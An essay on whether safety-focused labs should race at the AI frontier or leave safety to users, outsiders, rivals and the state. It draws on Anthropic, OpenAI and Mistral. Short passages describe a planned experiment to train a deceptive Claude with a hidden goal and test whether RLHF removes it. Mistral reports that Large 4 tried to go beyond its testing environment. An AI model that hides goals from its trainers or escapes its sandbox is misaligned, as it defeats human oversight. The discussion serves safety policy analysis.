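# Staying at the AI frontier for safety's sake, and leaving safety to others

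## The question and the terms it uses

Many people who build advanced AI think that it could end in catastrophe, but that stopping alone would achieve little because rivals would carry on. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend.) Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up its models at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported both remarks in September 2026 and described the dilemma behind them, which is that a company may fall behind if it slows down but may lose control of what it builds if it presses ahead. Mint's *AI labs' all-or-nothing race leaves no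 time to fuss about safety* had described the same worry in 2025.

A developer in this position can build and try to do so more carefully than its rivals would, build and leave most of the safety work to others, or stay out. Funders, customers, governments and job-seekers face the related choice of whether to support whichever builder seems least bad.

"We will leave safety to others" is shorthand for the stance of a company that does little itself to prevent harm and counts on users, regulators, outside researchers or rivals to do so. No developer appears to have used those words. A company might take this stance out of conviction or neglect, and from outside it can be hard to tell which.

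A safety-minded developer is one that says a main reason it exists is to reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. The term describes a developer's aim and doesn't imply that it acts responsibly. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thinks neither company is acting responsibly.

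### The main concepts

A frontier developer is a company whose best AI models are among the most capable in existence. Anthropic is one, as its model Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, in November 2026. A developer's lead is how far ahead, in time, its best model is of its nearest rival's. OpenAI once had a long lead, because no other model overtook its GPT-4 for about a year after March 2023.

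The counterfactual is what would have happed had a given developer stayed out or acted differently. Suppose Anthropic had kept Fable 5.2 to itself. The public would still have had a model close to it by the end of the month, because OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported. This small counterfactual has a fairly clear answer. It is much harder to say what the field would look like if Anthropic had never existed, since rivals' staff, money and plans might all have been different, and nobody can find the answer in a ranking.

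A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone would gain if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied this reasoning to countries when he argued against a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The problem's severity depends on what the parties want. A developer that would race even if everyone else stopped, because it could then win, will hold back only if forced, while one that would gladly slow down if it were sure the others would too needs only a promise it can trust. AI executives who ask governments to restrain the whole field talk as though they were in the second, milder situation. Their lobbying is not always consistent with this. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

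Free riding means enjoying a benefit, here safety, that others pay for. A company free rides if it waits for a rival to publish a way of catching dangerous requests and then adopts it without funding any such research itself. The term applies only if someone else supplies the safety, because otherwise the company goes without it.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that its researchers used GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so a second model with exactly that skill would add little marginal risk. But because the measure takes other developers' models as given, total risk can rise a lot while each developer truthfully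 reports adding only a little.

### Who is at the frontier

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers by any reasonable definition. Meta and xAI in the United States, and Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, are close enough to the frontier that whether they count depends on the definition used.

The most useful yardstick for comparing them over time is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, into one scale. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 150. A single score means nothing alone, but differences between scores do, and Epoch recalculates all of them together as new results come in, so a model's figure can shift slightly from one edition to the next. By Epoch AI's table of scores, the developers' best models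 stood as follows on 2 August 2026:

| Developer | Country | Best model | ECI score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 |
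| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 152.2–156.1 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 152.1–156.6 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 152.4–155.9 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 |

The intervals for Anthropic and OpenAI overlap almost entirely, so the order of the top two in August was close to a coin toss.

In the autumn, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second a few days later. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Part of that gap is due to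 a recent change in how the index works, which somewhat disadvantaged the Chinese models.

Which model ranks first depends on the task and how much one is willing to pay. Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the leading models tie at 62, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own test of commercially valuable work but rated it poor at software engineering. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4% on a benchmark of business workflows, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A buyer could defend choosing any of these three plausible leaders.

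### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led the ECI for a year, while the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, citing the Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee, reports that first place changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

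That figure is for models, and the lead passed between companies less often. Ordering Epoch's scores by release date gives the same 17 changes, but in eight of them OpenAI overtook its own model. Between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI held first place for three periods of six to seven months each, interrupted by Google for 16 days in spring 2025 and 23 days that autumn. So a company can stay in front for half a year if it keeps replacing its best model every couple of months.

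Epoch's later scores show at least two more changes of leader. GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September 2026 with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By November, both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had passed it to become the top two models on the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). That makes at least 19 changes by December 2026. The models that led between June and November kept first place for at most twelve weeks, so the median time in first place is still around seven weeks.

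### How far behind the open-weight models are

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The open-weight lag is how far such models trail the frontier. It matters for safety because users can remove a model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. When a company withholds a model with a dangerous ability, the lag is a rough guide to how long it will be before others can download a similar one.

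Epoch AI put the lag at an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 ECI points, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a similar figure from Mozilla. The newest estimate is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index built for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed model it matched, Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A lag measured this way grows daily until a better open-weight model is released, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Three to four months is a fair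 estimate for December.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider for hacking, the ability that currently worries governments most. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch's index of cyber skills. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

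The true lags are probably somewhat longer than these. Epoch AI cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to the benchmarks, which would inflate their scores, and Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached a given level in private well before releasing anything. The lag may also grow soon. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the United States has tightened access to rented chips in Asia while American labs have got better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Tom's Hardware reported a forecast that Chinese models could end up nine months behind, but Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after some of the tightening had begun.

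### What a delay costs

With leads this short, a modest delay can put a developer behind. The ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a developer is *g* points ahead and stands still while its nearest rival improves at that rate, its lead lasts *g*/14 of a year. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points in September, a lead that would last about 52 days. A company in that position could have spent an extra month on safety testing and stayed ahead, but an extra three months would have put it behind unless its rival paused too.

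This calculation is only a rough guide, because scores jump with each release rather than rising smoothly. The same formula converts the open-weight gap of 8 points into about seven months, but Epoch checked when closed models first reached those scores and found a gap of four months.

A company that loses first place may also regain it. In early August, Google DeepMind's best model was nearly eight points behind the leader on the ECI, at a level the frontier had passed the previous December. Within about three months, Google had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index. The two indices differ, but the recovery suggests that a large company with plenty of computing power can fall half a year behind and catch up. OpenAI, which paused parts of its frontier development in the summer of 2026, was back in the top two by November. A smaller company that relies on sales of its latest model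 to pay for the next one might find this harder.

Two things could change how much a few weeks matter. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and if such systems come to do most of the research, whoever has the best one could widen a lead of weeks. The second is the kind of delay. A company that holds back a finished model for more tests gives up sales and its place on the public rankings, but its researchers can keep using the model and training the next one. A company that stops training gives up progress on its next model.

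## The case for safety-minded developers staying at the frontier

People who build a technology they fear usually argue that others will build it anyway, and with less care. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all started from some version of this argument, though it has changed since 2015. OpenAI's founders worried mostly about who would control powerful AI. Anthropic later put more weight on research that it thinks only a frontier developer can do.

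### How the argument developed

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument to Elon Musk in an email of 25 May 2015, when he ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Altman thought the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, and said the project would support all regulation. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles the messages, which became public through a court case between the two men and OpenAI's own blog posts.

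Altman wrote in June that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but the safeguards he proposed were mostly about control. Five people would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world, and a bylaw would require the board's consent before releasing anything that might endanger humanity. Musk was preoccupied with Google's AI lab, DeepMind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, he feared its co-founder Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's whole staff, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

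In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI put a limit on the argument for staying at the frontier. It was concerned that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

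This promise follows from the original argument. If the goal is for a careful developer to get there first, one careful developer gains little by racing another that is already ahead. But OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, and it would have had to judge for itself whether a rival's values were good enough, at the moment when it had the most to lose by saying yes. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause among the arrangements OpenAI made to align its incentives with a good outcome.

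Altman left the Charter's promise out of *Our principles* (2026), a newer statement of how OpenAI operates. He wrote instead that he expected OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the status of the promise is unclear. Without the promise, the argument for staying at the frontier can justify racing against a developer one believes is just as careful.

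Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. They said they had left to build a safety-first company from the ground up, according to Vox in 2023. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic wrote that one major reason it existed was to do safety research on frontier systems, which requires an institution that can work with large models and also puts safety first. It acknowledged a "difficult trade-off", because safety-motivated research could speed up the arrival of the technology it was meant to make safe.

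Anthropic also claimed to have shown restraint. It said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it began deploying Claude only once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. It also said that it generally did not publish research that makes AI more capable. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the document, Matuschak objected that the company had not addressed the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, all of whom would gain from going faster, or explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work.

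Musk, meanwhile, was starting a new AI company, xAI. Hagy (2023) wrote that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were therefore racing each other to build a superintelligent but well-behaved version. Within about eight years, an argument against leaving AI to Google had helped launch three more developers.

Anthropic states the argument most briefly in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants its models to have. It calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic also concedes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

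The introduction to Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), applies the same reasoning to a pause. Earlier versions committed the company to safeguards regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers could no longer do useful safety research. The company says this situation has not yet arisen.

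The reasoning behind that claim doesn't fully support it. When one developer pauses, the fastest remaining developer sets the pace, and it isn't necessarily the least careful. If Anthropic had paused in August 2026, the leader would have been OpenAI, which paused parts of its own frontier development that summer. The developer with the weakest protections would set the pace only if skimping on safety made it much faster, or if each careful developer stopped in turn.

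### The premises and where they could fail

Put together, these statements amount to an argument with five premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming regardless of what any one careful developer does.
2. Who builds it changes the risk.
3. Safety research needs frontier models.
4. Standing at the frontier buys influence over rivals and over the law.
5. These gains exceed the harm done by speeding up the race.

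The argument depends on the claims about inevitability and the race. The other three claims describe separate benefits, and one of them alone might be enough to justify staying at the frontier. For example, a developer whose models were as risky as anyone else's could still do good if its research made everybody's models safer.

The claim that powerful AI is coming regardless fails if careful people, by refusing to build it, could stop it or delay it long enough to make it safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Karpf replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation shapes what companies find it profitable to build.

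These two positions are closer than they look. Amodei's premise is about what happens when one company acts alone, and in the same essay he called for the whole industry to slow down. If governments can slow every developer, the premise that AI is coming regardless holds only until they do. The premise is also stronger now than when Altman first relied on it. In 2015, he and Musk had one leading rival in mind. By August 2026, nine developers were within about ten and a half points of each other on the ECI, a gap equal to nine months of progress at the recent rate, so the absence of any one of them would matter less. Several of the nine exist partly because people acted on the premise.

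In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that it matters who builds AI, rejecting the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them, and the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

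This premise fails if nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe, because a careful builder would then be no better than a careless one unless it stopped. In 2023, Anthropic described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient and safety failures pose little catastrophic risk, whoever builds the AI. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. The builder's care therefore matters most in the intermediate scenario. Anthropic wrote that its job in the pessimistic scenario would be to gather evidence and sound the alarm, but warned that this scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. A developer relying on its own judgment to stop might therefore not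 recognize the danger until it was too late.

The blogger thezvi raises a related objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if competent engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which he says Amodei asserts without really arguing for it. He considers the best practices that Anthropic hopes to spread still "woefully inadequate". Amodei claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, but thezvi thinks the company only sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice. Even if safety is solvable, a developer that becomes less careful under commercial pressure carries nearly the same risk as its rivals.

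The premise about influence fails if rivals and lawmakers ignore the careful developer, or if the developer uses its influence to weaken rules. Anthropic says that commercial success gives it more impact on policy and industry norms, and a recent case gives this some support. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators should get the same access to a lab's systems as its employees, and Altman said that OpenAI would do this too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. This was a pledge, and such pledges may not be carried out. Still, Altman seems unlikely to have answered so quickly if an academic had made the proposal.

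But developers can use their influence over the law to oppose safety rules as well as to support them, as OpenAI's efforts against state proposals for mandatory audits suggest. Karpf questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that the company asking for a slower race is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei is sincere, Anthropic may favour the rules that suit it.

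### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that safety research needs frontier models:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Its examples were Constitutional AI, which trains a model to judge and revise its answers by written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge their claims.
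- Researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models can produce convincing evidence of it.

In a footnote, Anthropic added that access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a finished model, is not enough. It said that looking inside a model, retraining it or applying reinforcement learning requires developing the model in-house. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Vox in 2023 that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the ability to experiment on frontier models. OpenAI similarly wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from its most capable models.

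The companies making these claims need billions of dollars to build such models, and Vox noted that one could find Anthropic's version "more than a little self-serving". OpenAI's claim is also weak evidence, because a company that puts most of its effort into its newest models will do most of its good work on them, whether or not older ones would have been good enough.

One of Anthropic's experiments shows what the company had in mind. In 2023, Evan Hubinger was planning to build a deceptive version of Claude. It would have a public goal, such as giving helpful and harmless answers, and a private goal, hidden from the user, of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that rewards a model for the kinds of answers people prefer, to see whether the deception survived.

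Kaplan warned that RLHF might remove the deception, because naive deception is inefficient. Hubinger replied that this result would be hard to interpret, since it might only mean the researchers hadn't tried hard enough to make the model deceptive. This is a good argument for using a capable model. Even if a weak model stops deceiving people after training, a stronger one might have hidden its deception better. The experiment also requires control over training, which an ordinary API customer doesn't have.

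Other safety work needs much less than a frontier model. Mechanistic interpretability, Anthropic's main project for understanding the inside of models, tries to turn a trained network back into steps that a person can follow. Anthropic says some of its staff first found such steps in image-recognition models, before the company existed, and then extended the approach to small language models. There they discovered a mechanism that seems to explain much of how a model learns from examples in its prompt.

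Anthropic also planned to keep its most hazardous experiments away from the frontier. In the same 2023 document, it proposed training traits such as deception into small models that were too weak to be dangerous, measuring how the traits changed with size, and extrapolating to larger models. It said it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that for some of the worst problems, Anthropic itself was relying on small models for early warning of what large ones would do.

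Outsiders can also do more than they could in 2023, because open-weight models are now close to the frontier. Epoch AI's researchers showed, without a frontier lab of their own, that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. Anyone with enough hardware can retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro or study its internal workings, the kind of access that Anthropic said required building a model in-house. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by three to four months, so a frontier developer's head start in this kind of research is about that long, plus any time it keeps a model private before release.

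A few months could still be decisive if a dangerous trait first appeared at the frontier and AI systems were by then doing most of the work of building their successors. Outsiders can also learn little from downloaded weights about how a company trained a model or uses it internally. Evaluators with the same access as employees could learn some of this, if developers keep their promises to let them in. Anthropic also argues that research alone isn't enough and that somebody has to build the latest safety methods into real products quickly. That is a reason to have careful people inside frontier developers, though they might not need a company of their own.

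The premise holds for a narrower range of work than Anthropic claimed in 2023. Studying the newest models before release, and testing safety methods during their training, requires the cooperation of whoever builds them. Much other research can be done on models a few months behind the newest. None of the four reasons requires a developer to be in first place.

### When joining lowers the risk

A formula can show how much harm a careful developer can do by speeding up the race before that harm cancels the benefits of joining. Let r_o be the risk of catastrophe if an ordinary developer leads when powerful AI arrives, and r_c the risk if the careful developer leads. Let q be the chance that the careful developer leads if it joins. Even if it loses, its example, research and lobbying may make rivals safer, so let d be the resulting fall in their risk. Let a be the risk added by speeding up the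 race.

If the careful developer stays out, the risk is r_o. If it joins, the risk is

q·r_c + (1 − q)(r_o − d) + a

Joining lowers the risk when this total is below r_o, which simplifies to

q(r_o − r_c) + (1 − q)d > a

The left side is the most acceleration that joining can cause and still be worthwhile. Every number in the table below is invented, and risks are in percentage points.

| Case | r_o | r_c | q | d | Limit on a |
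|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and influential | 20 | 10 | 0.3 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Competition erodes its care and influence | 20 | 18 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Careful, but usually a close follower | 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Rivals cut corners to keep up | 20 | 18 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.1 |

In the first case, the developer's own care lowers the risk by 3 points (0.3 × 10) and its effect on rivals lowers it by another 1.4 (0.7 × 2), so joining lowers the overall risk if acceleration adds less than 4.4 points. If competition pushes r_c up to 18% and d down to zero, that limit falls to 0.6 points. In the last case, rivals respond to the newcomer by becoming less careful, and joining raises the risk even if it doesn't speed anything up.

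At these odds, a one-point fall in rivals' risk matters more than twice as much as a one-point fall in the careful developer's own, because a rival is more than twice as likely to lead. A developer that will probably lose should therefore care a lot about whether anyone copies it. The third case is relevant to thezvi's point that, by Amodei's own admission, a developer can set an example from second place. Following closely lowers the limit from 4.4 to 2.8 points, so it is the better choice if it cuts the added risk by more than 1.6 points.

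Small doubts about the premises can matter a lot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that without the newcomer nobody would build powerful AI in the period that matters. The risk of staying out is then 18%, and the limit in the first case falls from 4.4 to 2.4 points. Or suppose there is a 10% chance that safety is unsolvable and that building powerful AI would be catastrophic whoever did it. A careful developer that never stops can't get r_c below 10%, so it could match the figure in the first case only by eliminating every other danger.

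Under the formula, a second careful newcomer has a weaker case than the first. If an equally careful developer joins the one in the first case and has a 30% chance of leading, half of it taken from the first developer, the chance that a careful developer leads rises from 30% to 45%. If rivals have already learned all they will from the first newcomer's example, the second lowers the risk by only 1.2 points before counting acceleration. OpenAI's promise to assist a careful rival would have avoided some of this duplication.

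The formula is crude because it treats the leader as the only source of danger. Several developers may have dangerous models at about the same time, and a careful leader does little to reduce the risk of an accident at a rival. The formula also leaves out the benefits of AI, which Amodei considers enormous. The value of a is the hardest to estimate, and the people most likely to estimate it are founders who want to build. An error of a few points would reverse the answer in most of these cases.

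Deciding whether to stay is different from deciding whether to join. A developer already at the frontier cannot undo the acceleration it has caused, so only its future contribution counts, and if it closed, its staff and customers might go to less careful rivals. But a leading company that shut down for fear of what it was building might alarm the public and governments enough to slow everyone else. A company may well have been wrong to join and still be wrong to leave now. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that he had become convinced only in the preceding months that developers must improve their models more slowly, but he proposed doing so while continuing to compete.

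## The case for leaving safety to others

AI developers who want to leave safety to others can leave it to four groups: the firms that build products on their models, the outsiders who examine openly released models, the rivals ahead of them, and the state. Since 2023, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has argued or nearly argued for each of the four. Mistral's practice has changed a good deal over the same period, so the company is a useful test of these arguments.

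### The firms that build the product

Mistral's first model would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, while models from Meta, OpenAI and Google refused. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported that Mensch said this was "not a mistake". He compared a model to a programming language, which people can also use to write malware, and said "the application maker" was responsible for distributing AI systems safely. He thought it best to start with a model that would answer anything and then tell it what it could and couldn't answer. He left the model's maker one duty, which was to supply tools for restricting it.

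A downstream developer, meaning a firm that builds a product on a model someone else trained, knows things that the model's maker can't. A hospital that uses a model to sort emergency patients knows who its patients are, which staff will check the answers and what happens when an answer is wrong. The right reply to a question about fatal doses depends on whether a pharmacist or a distressed teenager is asking, and the firm running the app has a better chance of telling them apart. To make one model safe for every customer, a model maker such as Mistral would also need experts in medicine, lending and aircraft maintenance, whom its customers already employ.

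Several older industries do much of their safety work after manufacture, and this work catches problems that earlier checks missed. In 2011, US regulators told banks to test and challenge the models they relied on, including those they bought from vendors. Hospitals report side effects that were too rare to show up in drug trials. Airlines run their own safety departments, although Boeing and Airbus build the planes. But manufacturers are still responsible for safety. Boeing must satisfy a regulator before an airline can fly its plane, and a drug company must run trials before it can sell a drug.

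Mensch thinks that model makers would still have a reason to care about safety, because application makers pressed by regulators to sell safe products would demand better models. He called this "second order pressure", according to TubeGraph's notes on a podcast interview. It should work well for faults that hurt an application maker's own customers, since a bank whose chatbot gives bad advice loses money and will look for a better model. It works badly for catastrophic risk, because the bank loses nothing if a stranger elsewhere uses the same model to help make a weapon.

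A bigger problem is that some users never go through an application maker. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it directly, without filters, and nobody can enforce terms of use. A capable model can also write malware for someone who can't program, which a programming language such as C can't do. That difference undermines Mensch's argument, quoted in Willison (2023), that language models merely offer "a higher level of abstraction" than C and that nothing in their behaviour justifies different rules.

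Mistral has since begun doing some of the safety work it had left to others. In August 2026, it introduced Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, the kind of tool Mensch had said model makers should supply. Mistral also built safeguards into its largest model, Mistral Large 4, whereas the 2023 model had no moderation. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reported the company's claim that the new model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks.

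Other companies still leave tasks to those downstream, some more reasonably than others. SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, writes in its documentation for Grok 4.6 that the model is not meant for autonomous high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine without human oversight and expert checks. A hospital is better placed than xAI to provide those checks because it has doctors. In *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, a technical page for one of Mistral's models, NVIDIA tells developers to do additional testing with data from their own use before they deploy the model. The page also lists Mistral's method of collecting training data as "undisclosed". Developers can test how the model behaves in their products, but they can hardly trace a fault to data that nobody has described.

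### Outsiders who examine open models

Mensch told TIME in 2024 that he saw no risk in open-sourcing models, "only" benefits. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued the same year that open models should be safer than closed ones because more people could scrutinise them.

The argument for leaving safety to others comes from open-source software. When anyone can read a program's code, many people look for flaws, somebody writes a fix, and users install it. The search for flaws also works for open-weight models, because outsiders can examine them without asking permission. Repairing a model is harder, because a fault is rarely a line that someone can correct. Fixing it usually takes more training, which may not remove the fault completely. Nobody has to download the new model that results, and a person who wants the fault can keep the old one.

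Open release can also help people who defend computer systems. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral said that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the task. Defenders often have to exploit a flaw to prove it is real, and a closed model's filters can stop them. A company that runs an open model itself can set its own security policy.

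Attackers get the same freedom, though. If Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests and attempts were independent, which real ones aren't, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about even odds of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50). A developer that keeps its model's weights private can notice the 20 attempts and shut the account, but Mistral can't see what happens on someone else's server. An attacker with enough skill and hardware could also retrain the model to refuse less.

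By October 2026, Mistral had begun to treat open release as a risk. It conceded that Large 4 could make real attacks easier. It offered a preview through its own servers on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reported that Mistral planned to let cybersecurity experts and government authorities test a less restricted version before it published the weights. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, but that the company had expected this and prevented it.

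Just over three weeks is a short time to test a trillion-parameter model, and Mistral was still training it with reinforcement learning when the preview began. But starting with a preview was sensible, because Mistral could change its mind as long as the model ran only on its own servers.

Mensch seems to think that Mistral always has this option. In an interview with AFP in May 2026, he dismissed the idea of AI running amok and said that Mistral always deploys its systems "in environments where we can unplug them". That may be true of the systems Mistral runs for customers, but it isn't true of a model that anyone can download.

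Meta's case for openness has a different gap, because people can't tell from a model's weights how the company judged the risks before release. Meta has declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the most advanced models report how they assessed those risks. As of January 2026, it was the most notable company to have refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

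### The rivals ahead

A developer behind the frontier could argue that its models add little risk and that it can adopt the leaders' safety methods later. No company seems to advertise this as its policy. Mistral's CEO came closest when he spoke to a French commission of inquiry. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, he said that Mistral's models or Chinese ones could find the same security flaws as Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. He was arguing that the French army should not become dependent on Mythos. But if he is right, a developer behind the frontier could also say that one more model with this ability adds little risk.

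How much a follower's model changes depends on who can already use the abilities it offers. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their most capable hacking models. A downloadable model that hacked equally well would be available to everyone those companies had turned away, so it could add a lot of risk even though it did nothing new. A follower should compare its model with what a malicious person can already get, which may be much weaker than the best existing model.

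The follower has a better argument about research. Once a leader publishes a safety method, others can use it without leaving any less for the leader, and it would be wasteful for every developer to rediscover it. This kind of free riding does harm when it leaves nobody willing to pay for the research in the first place. Suppose a method costs $10 million to develop and would save each of nine developers $3 million. Together they would gain $27 million, but none would recover its costs by paying alone, so each may wait for another to do it. (These numbers are invented.)

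A follower that waits for the leader's safeguards may also build a dangerous model before it has them. Suppose the follower is *g* months behind the leader, the leader needs *m* months after first building a dangerous model to find and publish a safeguard, and the follower needs *k* months to adopt it. The follower then has a dangerous model without the safeguard for *m* + *k* − *g* months, if that is positive. If the lag is four months and *m* and *k* are three months each, the gap is two months. A closed developer could hold its model back for those two months, but if an open-weight developer releases during the gap, the unprotected copies remain in circulation.

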